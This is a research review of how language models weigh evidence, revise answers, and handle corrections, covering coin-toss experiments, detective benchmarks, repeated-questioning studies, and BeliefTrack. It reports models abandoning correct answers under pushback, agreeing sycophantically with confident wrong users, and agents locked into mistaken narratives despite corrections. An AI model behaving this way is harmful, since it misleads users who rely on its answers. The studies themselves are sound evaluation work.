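Coin tosses provide one. Suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown probability, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next toss is heads as

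$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. Suppose we predict a coin's chance of landing heads by adding one head and one tail to the tosses seen so far. One head in two tosses gives 2/4 and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so both predictions are 0.5. After one more head, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51. The new toss adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them, so a model that simply favoured the latest information would get this task wrong.

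To measure weight, Li and colleagues give a model old evidence with a proportion $\pi$ of heads, followed by $m$ new tosses with a proportion $\kappa$ of heads. They vary both proportions and fit a line to the model's final predictions:

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope $a$ measures how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, and $S$ measures the effect of the new tosses. For a perfect Bayesian with $n$ old tosses, the final prediction is $(n\pi + m\kappa + 1)/(n + m + 2)$. The slopes are then $n/(n+m+2)$ and $m/(n+m+2)$, so $w$ equals $n$. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes should be about 0.78 and 0.20. A model with slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 would have a weight of 20, so it treats 64 tosses as though they were 20. Taking the ratio also avoids penalising a model for squeezing all its predictions towards the middle.

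### The same evidence as a record or a summary

Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same coin-toss evidence both as an ordered record of every toss and as counts of heads and tails. The two forms should lead to the same answer, since the rule for $p$ uses only the counts. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

The nine models weighted 64 observations as if there were 20 to 53 of them when they were presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. Larger models were no more accurate. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest, which have at least 122 billion.

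The pattern of errors did change with size. In the models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the number of tosses stated in a summary had too little effect. Raising it from 8 to 64 should multiply the summary's weight by eight, but the weight changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5, depending on the model and the question. Two models of around 30 billion parameters erred in the other direction. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, they gave a summary of 64 tosses four to five times the weight of the full record.

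Li and colleagues compared records and summaries more directly, without fitting slopes. They selected records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved by the right amount in both cases, and only when the model was asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. When asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, which for a Bayesian is 100 times that probability, it gave the summary five times as much weight as the record.

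How much the models used new tosses also depended on layout. When sixteen new tosses appeared on a separate line, the models took some account of them. When the same tosses continued the line of the original record, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss didn't respond to them, and Qwen3-8B's barely did. Stating the new tosses as a count moved the estimates about twice as far as writing out each toss.

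Even a model's current prediction can depend on how the tester asks for it. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next item in the sequence followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be exact. Its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses followed the same record with a slope of only 0.02. When a source stated a rate, the estimate changed but the next-item prediction did not. A tester who looked only at the estimate could therefore miss the record's effect on the model.

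### Why writing down the counts helps

Li and colleagues also let three of the models reason before answering. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 observations then had the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total, which suggests that the answer depended on the written total.

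One explanation is that the models don't keep a running count of their evidence. They work out each prediction again from whatever text they attend to. When the tosses are listed one by one, a model may pick up roughly how common heads are but not how many tosses there were. A summary states the number of tosses, but a model can still read off the proportion and fail to use the total properly. Once the reasoning contains something like "40 heads in 64 tosses, plus 4 in 16", the model only has to do a short calculation with numbers already in the text.

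To test whether Llama-3.1-8B carries a running total forward, Li and colleagues blocked the positions after a 64-toss record from attending to its first 48 tosses. The vectors for the last 16 tosses had been computed with access to the earlier ones, so they could have contained a running total. They apparently contained little of one. With the first 48 tosses blocked, the model kept 34% of the slope and 29% of the weight that the full record produced, not far above the 25% of tosses it could still access directly.

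That result fits the explanation, but it comes from one small model, and Li and colleagues haven't identified the heads or circuits that do the re-reading. For the larger models, their advance predictions about what determines a belief's weight held in five of six cases, but their predictions about the form of that dependence held in only three of eight.

Some commercial models do better. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both the summary and the record a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the record's weight. Claude's reasoning step can't be switched off, so its result may have the same cause as the improvement in the open models.

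When an assistant replaces a long conversation with notes, the notes can preserve its current conclusion but still make that conclusion too easy or too hard to overturn when new evidence arrives. The error goes in different directions in different models, so no single correction factor would fix it. Recording the amount of evidence in the notes helps only if the model uses that number when it answers.

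### Steering a prediction without the evidence

If a prediction's weight comes from re-reading the evidence, a prediction with no evidence behind it should be easy to overturn. Li and colleagues tested this by steering the model with the average difference between its activations on coin-toss records with 75% heads and on records with 25% heads. They added this difference once, at the last few positions of a record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this shifted the prediction for the next toss by as much as the real difference in evidence would have.

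Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the shift, leaving at most 12% of it in Llama and 24% in Qwen. When the shift came from real records, 42% remained in Llama and 43% in Qwen. An equally long, unrelated passage about a town library left the steered prediction in place, so distance alone doesn't explain why the shift shrank after the new tosses.

The result was different in Qwen3.8-27B, where a shift written at sixteen positions kept 40% of its size after the new tosses, compared with 29% for a shift from real records. Three out of every four layers in this model carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier positions, which might explain why the shift lasted. But the model is also larger and newer than the other two, and Li and colleagues had no ordinary transformer of its size to compare it with.

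They also tried to add weight directly, using the difference between activations on long and short records. In Llama, this steering gave a short record a weight of 3 to 5 observations, compared with 17 for the long record. Copying activations from the end of a long record into a short one didn't transfer the weight either. An intervention can therefore make a model give the right current answer but still respond wrongly to the next piece of evidence.

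### Order effects in scientific evidence

Evidence outside coin-tossing problems varies in strength and relevance. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses a test built from published biological data. A model reads a hypothesis, such as that a drug raises a gene's activity in a certain cancer cell line, and up to sixteen related results. It then gives the probability that the experiment testing the hypothesis directly supports it.

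Igoe and colleagues tested for order effects by placing one compelling result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items. The other nine were neutral and always came in the same order. The position of the result shouldn't affect the probability. They used decibans to measure how much the odds differed when the result came first rather than later. Decibans are a logarithmic scale on which each additional deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26.

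Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, gave the result 0.69 decibans more influence when it came first. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the difference fell to 0.20. Claude Opus 5 gave the result 0.27 decibans less influence when it came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, came from a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained to output a probability directly instead of writing one. These differences are small: starting from even odds, 1.01 decibans moves a probability from 50% to about 56%, and 0.27 moves it by less than two percentage points. The same version of Qwen3 also had the best overall forecasts in the study, so a model can forecast accurately and still be affected by the order in which it receives information.

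Conflicting evidence caused a bigger problem for some models. Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with a constructed result of equal size in the opposite direction, then compared the pair's effect with the sum of the two results' separate effects. For Qwen3 without reasoning, these differed by 7.5 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds. The difference was 2.9 decibans for Qwen3 with reasoning, 1.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

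All the models also tended to change their probabilities too much. Igoe and colleagues grouped the changes by size and compared how often hypotheses turned out to be supported after large increases and after almost no change. Qwen3 without reasoning changed its log odds about eight times as much as the results justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. A general reluctance to revise can't explain this overreaction, though it might seem to explain old-value errors. The evidence came as short structured summaries, and half of the hypotheses were supported, so the amount of overreaction could be quite different when a model reads whole papers.

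## Tests on long stories

Unlike the evidence in the coin and biology experiments, clues in a story usually aren't labelled or plainly relevant to the question. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) gave language models a mystery about a signed book that disappears while everyone is searching for a cat. Rusty looks guilty because somebody has tucked a note into chapter 16, which Rusty knew was significant. The culprit is Uncle Ezra, a practical joker who had already staged one theft with a decoy and was the only person in control of the real book's hiding place.

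In a mystery like this, the reader has to work out that Rusty is no longer the best suspect by connecting details from different parts of the text and giving them more weight than the note. The text never states this directly. Someone who already suspects Rusty may also dismiss Ezra's decoy as a separate prank. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, did roughly this in one attempt. It named Rusty and mentioned the decoy only as an explanation for the first theft, not the second.

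The model had found that clue and explained it away, which is a failure to revise. A model might also name the wrong person because it missed the clue, so a wrong verdict alone doesn't show that the model failed to revise.

As in Belief-R, a model that reads everything in one prompt has not already given an answer that it might stick to. An early explanation could still affect how the model's vectors represent a later clue. The model may also name a suspect at the start of its written reasoning and then argue that this suspect is guilty. The studies below measure only what models write or choose.

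### Early commitment in detective cases

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Awareness before Action*, call the problem "logical inertia". A model forms a hypothesis before it has the premises it needs, then carries the error through the rest of its reasoning. Liu, Ji and Ping (2026), in *EVAR*, call it premature commitment and add that the model then rationalises its early judgement. Each paper proposes a procedure that makes the model check its premises before it answers.

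In Fan and colleagues' procedure, SABA, the model first lists the events of the story, attaches scattered details to the events they concern, and notes any conflicts. It then lists what it still needs to know to name the culprit, turns each gap into questions, and proposes a hypothesis for each question. It repeats this until no gaps remain or it reaches a limit.

SABA adds every hypothesis to the model's notes, so a bad guess can stay there. In EVAR, only supported hypotheses can influence the answer. The model first splits the story into short claims, each tied to its source sentence, and can't change this list afterwards. For each hypothesis, it then looks for supporting evidence, counterevidence, and premises that nothing in the story supports.

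Fan and colleagues tested SABA on Detective Puzzle, a set of 31 mysteries. Liu and colleagues built NarraCrime, which has 300. These are the scores for DeepSeek-V3 on the first set and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the second:

| | Average words | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | SABA or EVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective Puzzle, easy | 1,050 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 85.7 |
| Detective Puzzle, medium | 1,150 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 83.2 |
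| Detective Puzzle, complex | 950 | 40.7 | 45.4 | 79.3 |
| NarraCrime, easy | 864 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 85.9 |
| NarraCrime, medium | 1,065 | 48.7 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| NarraCrime, complex | 1,413 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 78.6 |

NarraCrime scores fall as the stories get longer, but the longer stories also have more suspects and more clues (an average of 13.4 in complex cases and 8.7 in easy ones). In Detective Puzzle, the complex cases are the shortest and still have the lowest scores. Over this range of lengths, difficulty seems to depend more on how the clues work than on the number of words.

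Neither study measures early commitment directly, because neither records the model's working answer partway through the story. Liu and colleagues use a substitute, the share of claims in the final answer that the annotated evidence doesn't support. On complex cases, that share was 28.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 8.6% with EVAR. The share of claims that contradicted the evidence fell from 12.7% to 3.8%. But a model that missed the decisive clue and guessed would also make unsupported claims, even if it hadn't committed to an answer early.

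Fan and colleagues report that on complex cases, SABA flagged 27% of its hypotheses as conflicting or weakly supported, and the model changed 60% of those in later rounds. These figures don't show whether the changes were right, or how often the model would have made them without the procedure.

### What the premise checks changed

Both teams removed parts of their procedures to see which ones mattered. SABA's score on complex cases fell from 79.3 to 61.7 without the step that looks for missing premises. EVAR's score fell from 78.6 to 71.5 when it admitted hypotheses without checking their support, and its share of unsupported claims rose from 8.6% to 17.8%. EVAR's score fell furthest, to 62.9, without the rule that gives harder cases more rounds of checking, but that rule isn't directly connected with early commitment.

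These comparisons probably overstate what each part contributes, because the cut-down procedures seem to have made the model less accurate than it was with no procedure. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning, the model got 82.0% right when asked directly, 76.7% using SABA without its search for missing premises, and 77.5% using EVAR without its rule for harder cases.

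EVAR also let the model write more per case. Liu and colleagues limited outputs to 512 tokens, but EVAR averaged 15.8 model calls per complex case, compared with 2.4 for step-by-step reasoning. The extra calls can't fully explain EVAR's higher score, since Graph of Thoughts, which explores and merges several lines of reasoning, used 35.5 calls and scored 69.6.

Some of the scores reported for Detective Puzzle are also hard to explain. It has only five easy cases, so if the score is the share of culprits named correctly, each run must score a multiple of 20%, and three runs can't average 65.2% or 85.7%. Fan and colleagues don't explain how else they calculated it. NarraCrime has a clear scoring rule. The model divides its probability among the suspects, and gets full credit for the part on the culprit and half credit for any on accomplices.

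Liu and colleagues also tested eight existing methods at three levels of difficulty. All 24 scores are within one point of the same methods' scores in Fan and colleagues' paper, even though Liu and colleagues used different cases and a newer model, and described the scoring differently. The cost figures for the eight methods are identical to a set in the earlier paper, although one paper calls them numbers of model calls and the other calls them relative costs. The papers share an author, and *EVAR* doesn't explain the match. Until someone does, the NarraCrime results shouldn't count as an independent replication.

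### Going back to a wrong decision

*StoryBench* (Wan and Ma, 2025) tested whether models can correct a decision after seeing its consequences. It used *The Invisible Guardian*, an interactive story with 86 decision points. In an early scene, the hero visits his old teacher, who accuses him of betraying fellow students, and the model has to choose between denying it and staying silent. A wrong choice may end the story at once or several scenes later.

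In one version of the test, the model learns immediately that a choice was wrong and tries again. In the other, called Self Recovery, the story runs on to a failed ending. The model must then name the earliest decision it thinks was wrong and resume from there. Each model had ten runs in each version:

| | Successful runs with immediate feedback | Successful runs in Self Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 2 |
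| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 2 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |

The gap is large for Claude and DeepSeek but small for the other two models. Wan and Ma changed the set-up halfway through the Self Recovery runs, filtering some vocabulary and limiting each input to 5,000 tokens. Some runs failed because of content filters or server timeouts. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

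Most models went back only one or two decisions, even when the error was further back. This is mainly a failure to locate the mistake, since the bad ending shows that something went wrong but not where. Models also often chose the same wrong option more than ten times, so Wan and Ma began to reveal the right option after nine failures in a row. This repetition looks more like a failure to revise, but it could also come from failing to locate the mistake, because a model that blamed another decision would have had no reason to change this one.

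### Answers recorded as evidence arrives

One part of AbductionBench measures revision directly. Over four to six turns, the model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a cyberattacker, such as its motives, techniques and past incidents. After each turn the model has to name the group responsible, with all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers still in the context.

Salimi and colleagues ran 50 cases on each of eight models. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. By their figures, the first answer was wrong in 326 runs, and the model corrected it by the end in only 7 of them. Two runs went from right to wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 40% of cases correctly on the first turn and 44% on the last.

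The models more likely failed because they lacked relevant knowledge than because they missed the new evidence, which was short and came just before each question. If a model hasn't learned which group uses a technique, reading about that technique gives it no basis for changing its answer. Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48% of runs and never found the right group.

Giving all the evidence at once to a model that hasn't yet answered would test whether the earlier answers caused the failures. They would be the cause if that model did much better, but not if it also got about 20% right. Salimi and colleagues ran these cases only in stages. They also ran each one only once, in a fixed order, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or at a minimum. So the result shows that the models rarely changed their answers, but not that they could have worked out better ones.

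### Reasoning that tests the wrong explanations

Salimi and colleagues also compared written reasoning that led to right and wrong answers in tasks where all the evidence was available from the start. A language model divided the reasoning into steps and labelled them. These are averages for three models:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that support or rule out some explanation | 45% | 39% |
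| Supplied observations used | 72% | 61% |
| Steps that consider the correct explanation | 36% | 16% |
| Point at which the final answer first appears | Halfway | Halfway |

When the models were wrong, they tested explanations almost as much as when they were right, but they used somewhat less of the evidence and gave the correct explanation much less attention. Part of the difference in attention is built in, because a model that ends with the correct explanation has to mention it. The figures also combine results for stories with results for medical, scientific and logic problems, and Salimi and colleagues didn't systematically check the labels.

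The last row shows that, on average, the final answer came up no sooner in wrong reasoning than in right reasoning. This doesn't fit a simple account in which errors come from settling on an answer too early. But the measure records when the answer first came up, and the model may have settled on it later.

An early verdict can also be correct. In a mystery about a stolen baseball base, GPT-5.6 Luna named the culprit in its first sentence in one attempt and only at the end in another, and was right both times. Visible self-correction is not a sign of success either, since steps that reversed an earlier one were more common around the middle of the reasoning when the final answer was wrong. This may be because harder problems lead to more changes of direction.

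### Narrative lock-in in agents

An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, may act on a mistaken explanation as well as state it. *Let It Go* (ICML 2026) proposes the term "narrative lock-in" for cases where an agent treats a fluent, self-consistent explanation as established fact, which then shapes how it reads evidence, plans and acts. According to the paper, even user corrections often fail, because the agent may interpret them using the same mistaken premise.

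The paper describes experiments designed to trigger this pattern in four models across eight kinds of task. It reports that the pattern is reproducible, and that an outside monitor which compares the agent's claims with the evidence can help the agent recover. The abstract calls these results preliminary and gives no figures, so narrative lock-in is still a proposed failure pattern. If a monitor does help, that would fit either explanation of the errors, because the monitor could supply evidence the agent had overlooked or make it reconsider evidence it already had.

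### Moving the decisive clue

A cleaner test would use the same mystery in three versions. The decisive clue comes near the start in one version and at the end in another, after the story has built a case against somebody else. The third version leaves it out. The tester pauses each version at several points to ask who did it, and at the end asks about the clue itself. The answers would help to separate the possible failures:

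| Verdict with the clue near the start | Verdict with the clue at the end | Can the model report the clue? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | No | It missed the clue |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | It didn't link the clue to the culprit |
| Right | Wrong, and the same as with no clue | Yes | It didn't revise |

The version without the clue shows what the model would have answered anyway. If the model already names the culprit in that version, the clue wasn't decisive. Putting the clue at the end also helps to rule out a simpler explanation for a failure to revise, that models overlook details in the middle of long texts. In some runs, the model should be asked for a verdict only once, after the whole story, because otherwise it might copy the name it gave at the previous pause, and its answer would be little evidence of how it read the story.

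AbductionBench's cyberattack cases come close to this design because they record an answer at each stage, but the evidence always appears in the same order. Changing the order had only small effects in the biology experiment in the previous section, but the labelled summaries used there made the strong result easy to recognise.

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) also reveals evidence in stages, using cases from a detective board game, and compares models with people. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. Models built for reasoning had an advantage early in a case, when there was little evidence. That advantage could fade because the models are slow to revise their answers, or because people catch up once they have more evidence.

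### Could the models just be missing clues?

Ordinary failures to retrieve information from a long text could explain most of these results. In the detective studies, clue coverage and accuracy rise together. On the complex Detective Puzzle cases, DeepSeek-V3 covered 58.7% of the important clues when it answered directly and 83.3% with SABA. Without SABA's step for gathering scattered details, coverage fell to 70.7% and the suspect score fell by almost ten points. Leelawat and Griffin also found that, among cases of 1,900 to 4,000 words, models did worse on the longer ones. A model that has missed the clues has no basis for revising its answer, so better search would help it more than a greater tendency to revise.

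But most of these detective stories are short. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored only 50.2 on the complex NarraCrime cases, which average about 1,400 words. In so short a text, such a model is more likely to overlook why a plainly stated fact matters than to lose track of the fact. Whether it sees why the fact matters can depend on which explanation it is considering. Ezra's control of the hiding place looks unimportant until someone suspects Ezra, so suspecting another character early on can cause a model to miss a clue.

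Clue coverage is also a poor guide to which clues the model detected, because Liu and colleagues calculate it from the final answer. A model arguing that Rusty took the book would naturally leave out the evidence against Ezra. It may have detected that evidence but given it too little weight, or it may not have detected it.

The sceptic's explanation is therefore enough to account for the detective scores, though the scores don't rule out a failure to revise. It works less well for the cyberattack cases, where the evidence was short and recent, but the models may not have known enough to use that evidence. Asking the model directly about the clue would help, but the question might prompt it to look for something it had missed. Researchers can avoid that problem by reading the model's internal vectors with a probe, as they have done for stories that contradict themselves.

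## Studies of corrections and answer changes in conversation

In a conversation, a model's earlier answer may interfere with a later correction. Suppose a user tells a model the start of Ana's story and asks where the key is, and the model answers that it is in the blue tin. The story and the reply now both mention the tin, so attention heads can read the old answer from two places when the user asks again.

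The user's next message may also contain correct information, incorrect information or no new information. "No, Ana moved it to the drawer" should change the model's answer, because the user is the only source for the story. "No, seven eights are 54" should not change it, because the model can check the multiplication. "Are you sure?" on its own should not change it either.

### Asking again without new information

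He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then sent the same short follow-up nine times in a row. On MathQA, a set of maths word problems, accuracy fell from the first answer to the lowest point as follows:

| Follow-up | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 40.7% to 30.1% | 30.3% to 24.6% |
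| "Are you sure?" | 41.4% to 36.4% | 31.6% to 26.8% |
| "You are wrong" | 41.0% to 29.1% | 31.5% to 19.1% |

The follow-up was the same whatever the model had answered, so it carried no information about that answer. Accuracy fell even when the follow-up was "You are wrong", which was true of more than half of the first answers. When He and colleagues repeated the question to Gemini without a follow-up, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points, so the length of the conversation explains little of the fall.

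They also tested two stronger models, adding a reworded version of the question to each follow-up. After the follow-up "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on MathQA, and GPT-4o's fell from 89.5% to 84.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Both models are now old, and the two question sets differ, so these figures don't show how current models compare.

### Answer changes as a Markov chain

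He and colleagues model these changes as a Markov chain with two states, "right" and "wrong", in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model that gets 80% of its first answers right. After each follow-up, it abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. Its second answers are right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$ of the time, and its third answers 73.2%. Accuracy falls even though the model corrects errors at twice the rate at which it makes new ones, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. It levels off when the two kinds of change balance:

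$$A_\infty = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{abandon}}} = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.1} \approx 67\%$$

A model with the same two rates but a starting accuracy of 50% would rise to 67%. So whether repeated questioning raises or lowers accuracy depends on the model's starting accuracy as well as on how it responds.

A similar rise occurred on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% accuracy and gained roughly two points over the conversation. He and colleagues suggest that the model was switching between options at random, which can raise accuracy when nearly all the first answers are wrong. If so, its accuracy rose even though it got no better at recognising its mistakes.

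On MathQA, the fitted chains predict that long-run accuracy will be lower than first-answer accuracy, by an average of 6.6 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 12 points for Gemini. These figures are extrapolations. For Gemini with "Are you sure?", the chain predicts a long-run accuracy of 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy measured across the ten answers was 36.4%. The chain also assumes that a model is equally likely to abandon any right answer, but a model probably keeps some of them however often the user asks.

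### Predicting a change of answer

He and colleagues then trained probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to predict whether it would change its answer at the next turn. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 0.50. With "Think again", the probe reached 0.89 by the third layer and stayed near that level, but with "You are wrong" it never exceeded 0.58. The model changed its answer too rarely after "Are you sure?" to provide enough training data.

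The early layers may be encoding something simple, such as the length of the conversation or whether the model has already switched once. The probe's score doesn't distinguish these from doubt about the answer. It also doesn't show whether a predicted change would be a correction or a new mistake, so an assistant that used the probe to block changes would block both.

### When one kind of answer follows another

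In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) use a two-state chain to test whether a hallucination, a refusal or a sycophantic answer makes another of the same kind more likely at the next turn. Each turn asks a new question, so they measure whether a type of behaviour recurs, not whether the model corrects a particular answer. They count any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They count an answer as sycophantic if the model agrees with a confident user who is wrong, or disagrees with a user who is right but says they are usually wrong.

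To measure persistence, they add the chance that the behaviour continues from one turn to the next and the chance that its absence continues. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. In the illustration above it is $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$. The excess over 1, which is 0.7, is the fraction of the gap between current and long-run accuracy that remains after each turn, so the gap shrinks from 13.3 points to 9.3 and then 6.5.

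The first three columns of figures below are averages for Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last comes from a further test on Llama alone.

| Behaviour and question set | Recurs after appearing | Stays absent | Sum | Sum with the question held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answer, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
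| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Disagreeing with an unsure user who is right | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Agreeing with a confident user who is wrong | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, which may make refusals look more persistent than they are. A model that refuses one dangerous request is likely to refuse a similar one next, even if the first refusal has no influence. When they shuffled the questions, the average sum fell from 1.31 to 1.06. They conclude that earlier behaviour carries over mainly when the topic stays the same, but the sum would also fall if similar questions simply led to similar answers.

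The last column helps separate these explanations because it compares answers to the same question after different kinds of previous turn. The sums stay above 1, so the conversation probably has some influence. For refusals they are much closer to 1, which suggests that most of the apparent persistence came from similar questions. The comparison is rough because this test used one model and only questions that had followed both kinds of turn.

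GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 on the factual and sycophancy questions. Simhi and colleagues left out refusals for these models because filters outside the model can also block a request.

### Hidden states and persistence

Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the residual stream reflects this persistence. They took the vector at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the layers, and averaged it separately over answers with and without a given behaviour. The angle between the two averages measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of answer. In Llama, the angle was 54 to 67 degrees for refusals and 11 to 13 degrees for wrong answers.

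Across 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles were associated with more persistence (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched from one kind of answer to the other, its vector turned only 77% of the full angle on average, as if it kept a trace of the previous state. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", but acknowledge they haven't shown that the geometry causes the persistence.

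Their shuffled conversations are evidence against a simple version of the trap. When the topics were mixed, most of the persistence disappeared, but the angles hardly changed. A large angle therefore isn't enough to keep a model in one kind of behaviour. The angle may just reflect how different the two kinds of answer are, since a refusal has little in common with a helpful reply, while right and wrong trivia answers look much alike. Patching or steering the vectors would better test whether they carry the influence of earlier turns.

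### Changing too easily

Models can also change their answers when given little reason to. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and asked again. In some tasks, another model argued with them for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer risky requests. In others, the models being tested read or researched material related to political questions.

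GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when the other model used facts to persuade it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases, respectively. After models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, the share of positions that changed was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 6.7%, and highest for Grok 4, at 27.2%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political positions after doing its own research, so random variation from asking the same question twice probably explains little of its shift in the other tests.

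Most of these questions have no agreed right answer, so a change isn't necessarily an error, and a relevant fact may be a good reason for one. To test whether relevant content caused the changes, Geng and colleagues took six of the texts and masked the sentences most closely related to each political question. With the conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases, both when given the full texts and when 200 relevant sentences were masked. This suggests that the general slant of a long text can change an answer even without an argument about the specific question.

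But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also produced changes in 90% of cases. The results therefore show only that the changes in Grok didn't require relevant content, though Geng and colleagues tend to suggest that such content is unimportant. The masking may also have missed some relevant arguments, because it selected sentences by their similarity in meaning to the question.

A model's stated positions and its actions can change by different amounts. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choice of action in 40.0% of cases, compared with 24.9% for its stated positions, while GPT-5's actions changed less often than its statements. A test that only asks for a model's opinion could miss some of the change in how it acts as an agent.

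Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested how six models respond to persuasion over several turns. The topics included factual and medical questions, where changing to a wrong answer is clearly an error. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, was extremely compliant.

### BeliefTrack: when to stay, update or ignore

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called BeliefTrack, in which a program can compute the right response to every message. It has two kinds of puzzle. In Rule Discovery, the model sees groups of three numbers, each labelled by whether it fits a hidden rule, and lists every candidate rule that is still possible. In Circuit Diagnosis, the model reads measurements from a circuit and lists every fault that could explain them.

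For example, suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10". The model learns that 3, 8, 1 fits the hidden rule. The numbers don't ascend and their sum is 12, so only the sum rule is possible. If a later message corrects the label to "does not fit", the model has to rule out the sum rule and restore the ascending rule. It can't do this by copying the latest value, because the correction doesn't state which rules are possible.

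Each puzzle comes in versions that test for three failures:

- **Failed Stay:** new evidence agrees with what the model already knows, but its list becomes wrong.
- **Failed Update:** a correction changes which candidates are possible, but the model doesn't produce the new list.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model is right without an irrelevant remark and wrong with one. The remark may praise a wrong candidate, claim authority for it, or put the model under emotional or time pressure.

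Xu and colleagues compared an untrained model with one that had a detailed prompt and two that they had trained by reinforcement learning. The prompt told the model to keep track of valid evidence, ignore everything else, and reconsider rejected candidates after a correction. In training, the reward was the overlap between the model's list and the right one, meaning the number of candidates on both lists divided by the number on either. Here are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

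| | Untrained | With prompt | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: Failed Stay | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Rules: Failed Update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Rules: Failed Isolation | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuits: Failed Stay | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Circuits: Failed Update | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Circuits: Failed Isolation | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

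The prompt made four of the six rates slightly worse. It reduced all six for the older Qwen2.5-7B, but most remained at 79% or higher. Training helped much more, including on the kind of puzzle the model hadn't trained on. It also reduced Failed Isolation, although the training examples contained no irrelevant remarks.

Xu and colleagues run each item several times and count it as a failure if any run doesn't produce exactly the right list. With scoring this strict, some failures may be slips in checking candidates rather than failures to revise. Better checking would also reduce all three rates and could transfer between puzzles. Giving the model the final, corrected evidence in a single message would show how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation.

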